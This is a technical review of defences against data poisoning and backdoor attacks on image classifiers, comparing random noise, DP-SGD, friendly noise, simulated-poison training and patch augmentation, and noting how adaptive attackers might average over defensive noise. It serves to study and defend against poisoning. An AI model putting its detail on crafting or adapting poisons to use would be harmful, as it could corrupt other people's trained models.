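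This first-order argument holds only while the features respond almost linearly to the noise. The next term in the approximation is ½ξᵀHξ for each feature, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its average, (σ²/2) × trace(H), generally isn't zero, doesn't shrink with more draws, and quadruples when the noise doubles. With large enough noise, the victim learns from the typical features of the poison's surroundings instead of those of the unusual point the attacker found. The 90% success rate suggests that noise of ±16 was too small to do this to the Bullseye poisons, but Geiping and colleagues didn't report how far the noise moved their features.

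### Frozen layers cannot adapt

Retraining only the last layer also removes one way a network can resist poisons. In Shafahi and colleagues' frozen network, one poison turned the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average. When they trained every layer of another network, even 50 poisons barely turned the boundary. The early layers had changed instead, so that the poisons' features returned to those of their own class. This is why end-to-end attacks needed more poisons and succeeded less often.

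When a network trains from scratch on noisy images, the noise discourages features that react sharply to small changes in the input. Noise can't do this in last-layer retraining, because the earlier layers are frozen. The poisons' features already surround the target's, and noise can only change the weights that the last layer gives to those features. Pretraining the network on noisy images might help, but Geiping and colleagues don't say whether they did this in the noise experiment, and an attacker who knows the pretrained network can craft poisons for it anyway.

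Other results suggest that the frozen layers matter. When Geiping and colleagues pretrained the network on simulated poisons and then retrained the last layer without a defence, Bullseye success fell from 100% to 20%, so most of the protection was in the frozen features. Liu and colleagues' combination of friendly and random noise also performed poorly in this setting, letting through 35% of Bullseye attacks and reducing clean accuracy from 92.1% to 79.4%.

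The setting is close to a worst case for the defender. The attacker knows the features exactly, and the victim pretrains and retrains on the same dataset, so the features are already tuned to the task. Many victims use public pretrained networks, which attackers can download, but usually adapt them to different data.

### Noise in the gradients

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) adds noise to the training gradients instead of the images. Its original purpose is privacy: it limits how much any one training example can influence the model, and therefore also limits a poison. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the training step uses

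(1/B) × [ Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂) + Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC ]

Clipping reduces any gradient longer than C to length C, and the noise then hides some of what remains.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested gradient clipping and noise separately. They found that poisons tend to produce larger gradients than clean examples, which makes clipping useful against a single poison. On a small CIFAR-10 network, clipping alone reduced the success rate of one-poison attacks from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise kept the success rate at 21% and reduced the accuracy loss to 15%.

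With clipping alone, attacks using several poisons on a simple classifier of shopping records still succeeded at least 94% of the time, although the attacker needed an average of 5.4 poisons instead of 1.1. Adding strong noise cut success to 7% and raised that average to 27.5, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that an attacker can overcome the noise with more poisons because the noise averages to zero, though this takes many more poisons than overcoming the clipping. They attribute the accuracy loss to noise that stays equally strong throughout training, while the useful gradients shrink as the model learns.

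Training from scratch on CIFAR-10 shows a similar trade-off. In *Witches' Brew*, reducing the success of gradient matching to below 15% lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points. Liu and colleagues measured 5% poison success at 75.7% accuracy, compared with 75% poison success at 93.5% accuracy without a defence. The network's size helps explain the loss of accuracy. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight's gradient at every step gives a noise vector of length about 33, far larger than a gradient clipped to length 1.

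The DP-SGD figures in Geiping and colleagues' experiment may understate what clipping can do, because the experiment clipped the gradient of each batch as a whole instead of the gradient of each image. When only the batch gradient is clipped, one large poison gradient can determine most of its direction. With batches of 128, clipping each image's gradient to a maximum norm of C would limit one poison's contribution to the averaged gradient to C/128.

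Differential privacy also comes with a proof. If κ is the privacy parameter, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy, and C₀ is the attacker's expected cost without poisons, then in the simplest form of the guarantee l poisons can't reduce that cost below

e^(−lκ) × C₀

The cost measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, so a higher lower bound on the cost means more protection. With 500 poisoned examples and κ = 1, the bound is e^(−500) × C₀, which is practically zero. Only experiments can therefore show whether DP-SGD gives any protection at this scale.

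### Training from scratch

Liu and colleagues' random noise at μ = 32 reduced the success of gradient matching poisons from 75% to between 0% and 5%, depending on the distribution. Their experiment differs from that of Geiping and colleagues in the attack, the size of the noise, the number of layers trained and the attacker's knowledge of the weights. The result contradicts the general claim that random noise is ineffective, but it doesn't show which of these differences mattered most. Doubling the noise would have quadrupled the part that doesn't average out, and training every layer would have let the network adapt.

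In Liu and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training did worse than random noise, although it had done better in the last-layer experiment. It let through 60% of attacks, with a clean accuracy of 92.0%. That high accuracy suggests a small training budget, so a larger one might have stopped more attacks but reduced clean accuracy further.

Random noise may look better in these results than it would against an attacker who expected it, because the gradient matching poisons weren't adapted to it. Borgnia and colleagues tested both ordinary and adapted attacks against mixup, a defence that averages several training images and their labels. When mixup averaged four images, 5% of ordinary gradient matching attacks succeeded, compared with 55% of attacks adapted to the defence.

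Borgnia and colleagues, who included several researchers from the original experiment, also reached a more favourable view of random noise that same year. They list additive noise among the augmentations that defeat poisons. Their best defence against adapted gradient matching was MaxUp, which creates four altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. On its own, MaxUp let through 20% of the attacks. It let through none when they added Laplacian noise, a random noise with more extreme values than Gaussian noise, at a scale of 16 brightness steps. With 20 trials each, the difference between four successful attacks and none could be chance (p = 0.11). Because the noise was added to MaxUp, the experiment also doesn't show how well noise alone would withstand an adapted attack.

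Later work has not settled that question. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) describes the effect of data augmentation on poisoning attacks as unpredictable and calls for more study. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each training image from a finite set of learned codes that can't reproduce most small perturbations. It reports poison success of 0% to 1.64% with clean accuracy of 91% to 95%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, random noise can match these poison success rates, but usually with lower clean accuracy, and the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable.

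## How does friendly noise work, and how much does its optimisation contribute?

Friendly noise is a separate perturbation for each training image, made as large as possible while leaving the model's prediction almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues combine it with fresh random noise at every training step. In their main test, this combination stopped all 20 gradient matching attacks, but so did uniform random noise alone, with almost the same clean accuracy. Other researchers later found friendly noise about as effective as Gaussian noise, so the optimisation seems to add little protection.

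### The sharp-loss account

The defence relies on the claim that poisoned images are fragile. A gradient matching attacker has to make a correctly labelled image produce nearly the same training gradient as the target with the wrong label. The attacker can change the image only slightly, so the gradient has to change quickly as the image changes. Liu and colleagues infer that attackers exploit "sharp" regions, where a small change to the input has a large effect on the loss and its gradient. They conclude that another small change should spoil the match.

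In this account, friendly noise moves each image away from the sharp regions. Random noise smooths the loss during training, so a small change to an image no longer alters its gradient much.

### How to compute the noise

For an image x, the friendly noise a is the perturbation that minimises

KL( p(· | x + a) ‖ p(· | x) ) − λ‖a‖₂, with every value of a between −ζ and ζ

The first term grows with the difference between the predictions for the noisy and clean images. The second favours large noise, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula doesn't limit how far the prediction may change, so with a large enough λ, the optimisation would favour more noise even if it made the prediction wrong.

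For small noise, the first term is roughly quadratic. If s is the size of the noise in some direction and κ measures how sensitive the prediction is in that direction, the objective is about

½κs² − λs

which is lowest at s = λ/κ. The noise is therefore small in sensitive directions and grows until it reaches the bound ζ in insensitive ones.

A ten-class classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, so they can vary in only nine independent ways. At most nine of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 directions therefore have a κ above zero, and random noise puts on average at most 9/3,072, or 0.3%, of its squared size into them. Small random noise is thus already almost "friendly", and optimisation can improve it only a little. This approximation fails for larger noise, where friendly noise could have an advantage.

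The full defence, which Liu and colleagues call FRIENDS, has three stages:

1. Train the network for five epochs with random noise only.
2. For each image, start from a small random perturbation and take gradient steps on the objective above. Store the result.
3. For the rest of training, add the stored friendly noise and a new draw of random noise to each image at every step.

The five-epoch warm-up is a compromise. The defender should compute the noise before the poisons take effect, which takes at least a few epochs. But the network must already classify reasonably well, because preserving poor predictions would not be useful.

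In the main experiments, both the bound ζ and the random noise level μ were 16 brightness steps. The optimisation changed some pixels by the full 16 steps and left others almost untouched. Liu and colleagues interpret the heavily altered areas as those the network has learned robustly.

### Results against poisons

On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, friendly noise combined with Bernoulli noise reduced the success of gradient matching from 75% to 0% and clean accuracy from 93.50% to 91.52%. With weaker poisons, limited to 8 brightness steps instead of 16, poison success fell from 50% to 0% and accuracy fell by the same amount as before.

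The clearest advantage of friendly noise over other defences was speed. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the strongest setting of Geiping and colleagues' defence, which trains on simulated poisons. Both stopped every attack. The lightest setting of Geiping and colleagues' defence let through three of 20 attacks but kept accuracy at 93.27%. The difference between three successful attacks and none could be chance (p = 0.23), so a defender with time to spare might prefer that setting.

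Sleeper Agent backdoors were harder to stop. Over 24 poisoned datasets, friendly noise with Bernoulli noise cut their average success rate from 83.48% to 21.52%, while accuracy fell from 91.56% to 89.76%. Spectral signatures, a filtering defence, cut the success rate to 37.17% at similar accuracy. The standard error of the difference between the two defences is about 13 points, so it is uncertain which works better. In a second test, which had higher clean accuracy and probably used longer training, the success rate fell from 91.72% to 31.20%.

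The defence did worst when the victim retrained only the last layer. Bullseye Polytope's success fell from 100% to 35%, but accuracy also fell, from 92.13% to 79.35%. With the feature collision attack, success fell to 30% and accuracy to 79.07%. The frozen layers could not adapt to the noise, which may explain much of the lost accuracy.

The reported result against MetaPoison, an attack that simulates several steps of the victim's training, makes friendly noise look better than it is. Accuracy rose from 87.61% without the defence to 90.82% with it, but only the defended network used random flips and crops, and Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to these. *HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) repeated the test without flips and crops for either network. Accuracy was then 87.48% without the defence and 78.26% with it, while the number of successful attacks fell from four out of five to one out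 of five.

### Removing one component at a time

Liu and colleagues also tested friendly noise and random noise separately against gradient matching. The table adds the root-mean-square (RMS) size of each noise, which is the square root of the average squared change per value. For friendly noise, this figure is an upper limit, because some pixels change by less than the bound.

| Noise during training | RMS size, in brightness steps | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
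|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75% | 93.50% |
| Friendly, ζ = 32 | up to 32 | 10% | 91.73% |
| Gaussian, μ = 32 | 32 | 0% | 89.46% |
| Bernoulli, μ = 32 | 32 | 5% | 89.31% |
| Uniform, μ = 32 | 18.5 | 0% | 91.61% |
| Friendly and Gaussian, both 16 | up to 22.6 | 0% | 91.50% |
| Friendly and Bernoulli, both 16 | up to 22.6 | 0% | 91.52% |
| Friendly and uniform, both 16 | up to 18.5 | 5% | 91.91% |

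The supplement that Liu and colleagues published with the original paper gives the same figures for friendly noise with Bernoulli noise.

Uniform noise alone matched the best combinations on both measures. It lost only 1.9 points, about the same as the combined method, and requires no warm-up, stored noise or gradient steps on the images. Liu and colleagues argue for combining the two kinds of noise by citing the results for Gaussian and Bernoulli noise, which lost more than 4 points.

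At μ = 32, uniform noise has an RMS size of 32/√3, or about 18.5, while the Gaussian and Bernoulli noises were about 1.7 times as large. This difference alone may explain why they reduced accuracy more. Combining them with friendly noise raised accuracy by about 2 points, but it also halved the random noise to μ = 16. Without a test of random noise alone at μ = 16, we can't tell whether the friendly noise contributed to the gain.

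Two defences in the table happen to use almost the same amount of noise. Friendly noise of size 16 combined with uniform noise up to 16 has an RMS size of √(16² + 16²/3), or about 18.5, which is the same as uniform noise up to 32 used alone. The combination let through one more attack and had 0.3 points higher accuracy. The optimisation may explain that small gain in accuracy, but the combination also contained slightly less noise wherever the friendly part stayed below its bound.

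Friendly noise alone is better evidence that the optimisation protects accuracy. It kept accuracy 2.4 points higher than Bernoulli noise did with the same limit of 32 steps per value. However, two of the 20 attacks succeeded against it. Across all the defended versions, the number of successful attacks ranged from zero to two, and even that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.49), so the results can't be used to rank the versions on protection.

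Two further tests suggest that the details of the optimisation matter little when random noise is also present. The first replaced the ℓ2 norm in the objective with the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. Every version stopped all the attacks, with accuracy between 91.37% and 91.52%. The ℓ∞ result is surprising because that norm depends only on the largest value in the noise, so the norm term favours enlarging only that value at each gradient step.

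The second test computed the friendly noise on a different network from the one it protected. Noise from AlexNet and LeNet, two older and simpler networks, again gave 0% poison success on a ResNet-18, with accuracy of 91.27% and 91.39%. Liu and colleagues point out that this saves computation. The results are also consistent with the Bernoulli noise providing most of the protection in all these tests.

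### Friendly and Gaussian noise at equal accuracy

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) compared the two kinds of noise more directly. It proposed a new defence and used both noises as baselines, adjusting the size of each until its accuracy was as close as possible to that of the new defence. Both noises were added in a clean-up step before training, with no new noise at each training step, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of optimisation.

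They split each poisoned dataset into an unchanged reference set and a remainder to which they added noise. They tested 15 versions of this split, varying the size of the reference set and the share of poisons in it. With 20 gradient matching attacks per version, 47 of 300 succeeded against Gaussian noise and 45 of 300 against friendly noise. Accuracy was between 90.4% and 91.0% in every case. The 300 trials are not independent, because the same 20 poisoned datasets seem to recur in each version, but they give no sign of an advantage for friendly noise.

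The backdoor results were similar. Averaged over the 15 versions, the trigger succeeded on 37.4% of images with Gaussian noise and 36.3% with friendly noise. Friendly noise was not clearly better overall, because its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. When a real detector, rather than a simulated one, chose the reference set, friendly noise did worse than Gaussian noise in four of five tests. In the most extreme of these, the trigger succeeded on 57.4% of images with friendly noise and 39.1% with Gaussian noise.

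Huang, Gong and Reiter blame the optimisation objective. Friendly noise is optimised to preserve the predictions of one model, trained on the poisoned data, but the defender then trains a different model on the altered data, and the noise may harm that second model even if it doesn't harm the first. The results with AlexNet and LeNet suggest that this mismatch needn't reduce accuracy much, since noise from quite different networks worked almost as well.

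### Later benchmarks

Three later papers tested the combined defence, and all found a greater loss of accuracy against gradient matching than Liu and colleagues did. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the result with no defence, and the figure after it is the result with friendly noise and random noise together.

| Source | Attack | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient matching | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.5% |
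| Huang, Gong and Reiter | Gradient matching | 85% → 0% | 92.0% → 88.5% |
| Van and colleagues | Gradient matching | 100% → 0% | 93.7% → 89.2% |
| *PUREVQ-GAN* | Gradient matching | 44% → 0% | 94.8% → 91.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope | 100% → 35% | 92.1% → 79.4% |
| Van and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope | 100% → 60% | 91.4% → 89.5% |
| *PUREVQ-GAN* | Bullseye Polytope | 46% → 8% | 89.8% → 87.8% |

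The protection against gradient matching is consistent across the four papers. Van and colleagues ran only five trials per attack, so their figures are rough. *PUREVQ-GAN* extends *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which used 100 gradient matching trials. If *PUREVQ-GAN* used the same number, its result is stronger, because no successful attacks in 100 trials would make a true success rate above about 3% unlikely.

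The defence reduced accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points in the later tests, compared with 2.0 in the original. Part of this loss doesn't depend on poisons. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, Van and colleagues measured 93.86% accuracy without the defence and 89.25% with it. They also found that the defence increased training time by about half, from 1,600 to 2,426 seconds.

Results against backdoors were less consistent. Huang, Gong and Reiter found that the combined defence cut backdoor success from 89.5% to 12.9%. *PUREVQ-GAN* reports that the success of Narcissus, a backdoor attack that needs little knowledge of the training data, fell from 44.0% to 8.3%. The standard deviation of the 8.3% figure was 22 points, so the trigger must still have worked well in some trials.

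JPEG compression, which adds no noise and involves no optimisation against the classifier, stopped these poisons as well as friendly noise or better. In the *PUREVQ-GAN* comparison, the attack success rate with JPEG was 0% for gradient matching, 1.8% for Narcissus and 0% for Bullseye Polytope. Accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with friendly noise in the gradient matching test, but about 2 points higher for Narcissus and 2.6 points higher for Bullseye Polytope. Bhat and colleagues likewise found that JPEG often outperformed the best earlier defences.

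A different objective may make optimised noise more useful. Van and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how changing a training image would alter the model's loss on other images. They estimate how each pixel affects the loss on 1,000 validation images, then change the pixels in the direction that should lower that loss. Their noise also stopped all five gradient matching attacks, and accuracy was 93.0%, almost 4 points higher than with friendly noise. Against Bullseye Polytope, one attack in five succeeded, compared with three in five for friendly noise, but this difference could be due to chance.

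Van and colleagues altered only the most influential half of the training images, but this selection explains little of the gain. In a separate test against untargeted poisons, altering every image instead of a quarter of them lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. The validation images may matter more, because they give the defender information that friendly noise doesn't use. Van and colleagues' objective also doesn't reward large noise, so the images may have changed less than they do with friendly noise.

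### Attackers who know about the noise

Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows the procedure could get around the friendly noise. They rely on the random part, because an image with p values has 2^p possible Bernoulli patterns, which they consider too many for an attacker to take into account. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the number of patterns is 2^3072, which has 925 digits.

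An attacker can average the gradient over a sample of noise patterns, as in expectation over transformation. The error then depends on the sample size and on how much the gradient varies between draws, so the number of possible patterns is the wrong measure of difficulty. The victim also relies on sampling. Training for 80 epochs with 500 poisons applies only 40,000 noise patterns to the poisoned images, yet the network learns to classify under the noise.

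Sampling could still require a lot of computation if gradients from different draws have little in common, but the number of possible patterns doesn't measure how similar those gradients are. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim in their abstract that adaptive attacks "cannot break" the defence because of its random component. If the random component does provide the protection, there is also reason to doubt that the optimised component is needed.

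### Are poisons really in sharp regions?

Liu and colleagues have explained the role of sharp loss regions in two ways. In the published abstract, attacks "introduce local sharp regions of high training loss", and the model learns the poison by reducing that loss. In a 2023 revision, they write instead that attackers exploit sharp regions to alter an image's gradient or features. Only the first explanation implies that poisons are hard for the model to fit.

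Neither version shows that poisons are fragile. A linear function has no sharp regions, yet its output changes far more in response to an attacker's change than to random noise of the same size. A poison can therefore depend on a small, precise change and still survive random noise, as most of the Bullseye poisons did in Geiping and colleagues' experiment.

The main evidence for the account is a measurement of how much the network's predictions vary under small random changes to each training image. This variation fell when Liu and colleagues added friendly noise and fell further with random noise. Training on noise should have this effect whether or not sharpness makes poisons work. A more direct test would check whether the loss is sharper around poisoned images than around clean ones in the same network.

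The objective for friendly noise also contains no measure of sharpness, only the prediction and the size of the noise. For the last layer, the training gradient of an image is

(p − y) φ(x)ᵀ

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y the correct label written as a vector and φ(x) the image's features. Friendly noise keeps p almost constant, so it can disturb this part of a poison's gradient only by changing the features. The objective doesn't require the features to change, though large noise probably changes them anyway.

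Bhat and colleagues repeat the sharp-loss account but also offer evidence for a different one. They trained an energy-based model, which assigns higher energy to images that look less natural. Poisoned images had much higher energy than clean images. Poisons may therefore be removable because they are unnatural, whatever the shape of the classifier's loss. This would help explain why JPEG works, since it discards fine detail without using a classifier.

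Whether poisons have high training loss may also depend on the attack. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *FLARE* that many methods for cleaning datasets assume the opposite of the high-loss account. These methods assume that a model learns the link between trigger and label more easily than it learns ordinary features, which Hou, Luo and colleagues also dispute. Measuring the loss on poisoned and clean images throughout training, for several attacks, would show where either assumption holds.

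## Does noise optimised against one attack protect against another?

Noise optimised against one attack often protects against another that works in a similar way, but it can do worse than random changes when the attacks differ. Training on one kind of simulated poison protected networks against several other attacks that also spread faint changes over whole images. Against attacks that use small visible patches, optimised patches gave little or no protection, while patches cut from other images worked much better. Adversarial training has worked against many kinds of unlearnable examples, but image transformations optimised against one kind often fail against another.

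### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues adapt adversarial training by poisoning their own training batches. For each batch, the defender takes four steps:

1. Put each image in a "poison" group with probability s, and otherwise in a "target" group.
2. Choose the most common label in the poison group as the wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the poison group with five steps of gradient matching, so that training on it would teach the current model this wrong label.
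4. Train on both groups with their correct labels.

Sharing one wrong label matters because the gradients for many random wrong labels would largely cancel out. A real gradient matching attacker takes 250 steps but must craft the poisons on a surrogate model. The defender can use the exact weights of the model being trained, so each step is more effective.

Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of poisoned images and found that the defended network assigned the images near the target to the target's true class, as if their training labels were wrong. The poisons therefore no longer caused it to misclassify the target.

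The table shows whether simulated gradient matching also protects against other attacks. Every attack in it changes training images within an ℓ∞ budget, including the hidden trigger backdoor, whose trigger patch appears only at prediction time. The last two columns give poison success after training with s = 0.75.

| Attack | Layers the victim trains | No defence | Simulating the same attack | Simulating gradient matching |
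|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, after pretraining | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Last only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Gradient matching (squared error) | Last only | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | Last only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

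The protection clearly carried over. For the targeted attacks, the last two columns differ by at most three successful attacks, which could be chance. Judging by the standard errors, some of these results come from only 10 or 12 trials. For the hidden trigger backdoor, simulating gradient matching worked 21 points better than simulating the backdoor itself, with a standard error of about 7. Geiping and colleagues compare this with adversarial training, where training against the strongest attack also protects against weaker ones.

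The attackers knew about the defence where possible. When the victim started from a pretrained network, the attackers had the defended network's exact weights. Geiping and colleagues also tried adding simulated poisons while crafting the real ones, but this weakened the attack because the extra changes obscured the gradient.

In training from scratch, defending against gradient matching lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and raised the training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours. Defending against MetaPoison by simulating gradient matching lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 78.4%, a drop about 3 points larger than when the defence simulated MetaPoison itself.

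A milder setting may not protect enough. In last-layer training, a defence that simulated Bullseye Polytope stopped few Bullseye Polytope attacks at s = 0.25, and 70% still succeeded at s = 0.5. At s = 0.75, protection was similar to that of ordinary adversarial training at ε = 8, but accuracy was about 11 points higher, at 88.6%.

### Optimised patches against backdoors

The results reverse for visible triggers. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 trigger, either a noisy checkerboard or the Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

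Geiping and colleagues defended against such triggers by putting patches on training images while keeping the correct labels. The simplest version puts the same patch on a random pair of images. If the two images belong to different classes, the patch can't predict the label, which discourages the network from relying on patches. The defender can fill the patch with random noise, optimise its content for the worst effect, or copy it from another image in the batch. They equate the last option with CutMix, an existing data augmentation method.

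| Patches added in training | Success of noisy trigger | Success of logo trigger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% | 17 minutes |
| Random noise | 29.77% | 66.06% | 20 minutes |
| Random noise, larger patches | 33.87% | 54.45% | 20 minutes |
| Optimised | 62.70% | 79.86% | 6 hours |
| From other images | 25.80% | 25.62% | 17 minutes |

Optimised patches took about 18 times as long as random ones and had no clear effect on either trigger. Their 7-point improvement against the noisy trigger had a standard error of 13 points. Random patches cut that trigger's success by 40 points, with a standard error of 8.

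Geiping and colleagues suggest that the worst possible patch is hard to find. A 4 × 4 colour patch has 48 values, each free to vary across its full range, so gradient steps may stop at a patch that is far from the worst. The experiment therefore shows only that this optimiser failed; a better one might succeed.

They also conclude that noise patches mainly protect against noisy patterns. Random noise therefore had an advantage in the first test, where the noisy checkerboard resembled the patches used in training. It was much less effective against the logo. Larger noise patches helped somewhat, but they lowered clean accuracy by nearly 3 points.

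Patches from other images worked equally well against both triggers and lowered clean accuracy by only about half a point, but the triggers still worked on a quarter of the test images. The patches probably cover a wider range of colours, edges and textures than noise does. Their effect on both triggers fits the earlier finding in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) that modern augmentation mitigates both backdoor triggers and optimised poisons when models are trained from scratch.

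### Why one pattern per class ruins learning

With unlearnable examples, the data owner adds the noise and the scraper tries to undo its effect. Whether random noise protects the data depends on how the owner assigns it to images. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, note that a ResNet-18 still reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every image has its own random noise. If all images of a class share one random pattern, accuracy falls to about 10%, which is no better than guessing.

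A shared pattern gives the network a shortcut. Suppose that class c has a pattern v_c whose d values are each +ε or −ε at random. A linear detector can multiply an altered image x + v_c by this pattern:

v_c · (x + v_c) = v_c · x + dε²

For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the last term is about 3.0. With another class's pattern, the term is random and only about 0.05 in size, because independent random patterns are almost perpendicular. The image's contribution, v_c · x, is also random, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 for an image of medium brightness. The correct class therefore usually gets the highest score, whatever the image shows.

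Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, tried this detector on CIFAR-10 and found that it classified 49,963 of 50,000 altered training images correctly. A linear network trained on the unaltered images could fit only 46.5% of them. They also proved that such data are linearly separable with a probability of at least

1 − NC × (2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

where N is the number of images and C the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 this bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With the same N, C and ε, it would become informative only for images with more than about 250,000 values, or roughly 290 × 290 colour pixels. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is therefore the experiment.

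Independent random noise gives the network no shortcut, because the noise on one dog picture carries no information about the noise on the next. The network can only do well on new images by learning what dogs look like. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that independent random noise with ε = 8/255 lowered accuracy only from 94.56% to 90.52%.

One random pattern per class is still fragile protection. Huang and colleagues found that a scraper can get around it by stopping training at about the fifteenth epoch, before the network comes to depend on the pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that averaging the images of a class reveals the pattern. With patterns of ℓ2 size 1, accuracy was 18% for a ResNet-18 but 87% for an EfficientNet. With patterns half that size, the ResNet-18 reached 94%. Halving the pattern halves the picture's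 contribution to the detector's score but quarters the term that identifies the class, so the shortcut becomes harder to detect.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' own noise is different for every image but follows a rule for each class. They start from Gaussian noise and compute each further value from the eight before it in a 3 × 3 window:

x_t = β₁x_(t−1) + β₂x_(t−2) + … + β₈x_(t−8)

The coefficients β are fixed for each class and colour channel. A small filter of these coefficients gives exactly zero on the noise of its own class, so a convolutional network can easily learn the rule. A ResNet-18 reached only 11.75% accuracy on this data, and 14.28% when the noise was half as large. With two kinds of optimised noise at the larger ℓ2 size, accuracy was 17% and 27%. The owner can therefore protect the data without gradient steps by adding noise whose structure reveals the class.

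### Which defences work against several kinds

Someone who trains a model on scraped images gains little by adding random noise to them. Fowl and colleagues optimised their poisons to make a model trained on clean images mistake each class for a particular other class. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images had 7.25% accuracy without a defence, 6.55% with random noise of the same maximum size as the poison, and 83.01% with adversarial training. As in the Bullseye Polytope test, the random noise can average out during training.

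Adversarial training also worked against very different kinds of protection. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested it on six, including autoregressive noise, random patterns and optimised noise, all with an ℓ2 size of 1. When the training noise was limited to 0.5, accuracy was between 79.7% and 83.0% for all six, compared with 81.2% on unaltered data. When it was limited to 0.125, accuracy ranged from 33% to 86%, so the kind of protection matters much more when the training noise is small.

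Adversarial training probably protects this broadly partly because it recomputes its noise against the current model. If the model starts to rely on a shortcut within the budget, the next round of noise can target that shortcut, whatever its form. The budget still limits what the scraper can remove. Zhu and colleagues proved that an owner with more than four times the scraper's training budget can create data that remain linearly separable even under adversarial training.

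Because simple networks can learn many of these shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues also propose a defence that needs less computation. They adversarially train a two-layer network, use PGD to find noise that makes the data hard for this network to classify, and combine the noise with strong augmentation. They report that this can outperform full adversarial training. If so, noise optimised on a small network can protect a much larger one, as long as both would learn the same shortcut.

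The effectiveness of fixed image transformations varies more between attacks. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023), converting images to greyscale gave 91.1% accuracy on Huang and colleagues' unlearnable examples but only 10.0% on those of Fowl and colleagues. JPEG compression gave between 81% and 85% on all five kinds tested, but it also limited accuracy on clean images to 85%.

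### Searching for transformations or sampling them at random

*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) compares optimised and random image transformations more directly. These transformations, such as shearing, colour adjustment and blur, are not additive noise, so the results apply to noise only by analogy.

They first train a surrogate ResNet-18 on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut. With the surrogate fixed, they use gradient steps to choose combinations of up to 18 transformations T that maximise

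L(surrogate, T(x), y) − 0.1 × (change in features) − 0.1 × (change in pixels)

The first term rewards transformations that break the shortcut, and the other two penalise transformations that destroy the image, using features from a separate pretrained network.

The random baseline samples combinations from the same kind of set without this search. A third method, UEraser, uses three hand-picked transformations. In all three methods, the model trains for the first 50 epochs on whichever of several transformed versions of an image has the highest loss, then for the remaining 150 on a single version. Even the random baseline therefore involves some optimisation, because it selects the highest-loss version during the first 50 epochs.

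The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on protected CIFAR-10 images. NTGA derives its perturbations from a mathematical approximation of neural networks, DeepConfuse trains a network to generate them, and SEP uses models saved at several points during training.

| Protection on the data | Data used for the search | Gradient search | Random sampling | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
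| Error-minimising (Huang and colleagues) | Same | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| NTGA | Same | 85.88% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| NTGA | Error-minimising | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Autoregressive | Error-minimising | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| DeepConfuse | Error-minimising | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |
| SEP | Error-minimising | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |

The search did better than random sampling when its data had the same protection as the training data, but 20 to 26 points worse in three of four cases when the protection differed. Similarly, structured noise added at prediction time and shaped by one natural image change rarely helped against another. The table leaves out a fifth transfer test, on Fowl and colleagues' poisons, because its reported figures for the search and for random sampling are identical to those for error-minimising noise, possibly because of a copying error.

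The search's advantage in the matched tests is less certain than it looks. On error-minimising noise, it disappeared with two other networks, where the search and random sampling were level at about 83% on a ResNet-50 and 77% on a MobileNetV2. On NTGA, the search led on all three networks by 6 to 17 points, but this version could also use greyscale, which the earlier one could not. The random baseline's figures are identical in both sets of NTGA results, so Dang and colleagues probably didn't rerun it with greyscale. Some of the lead may therefore come from greyscale.

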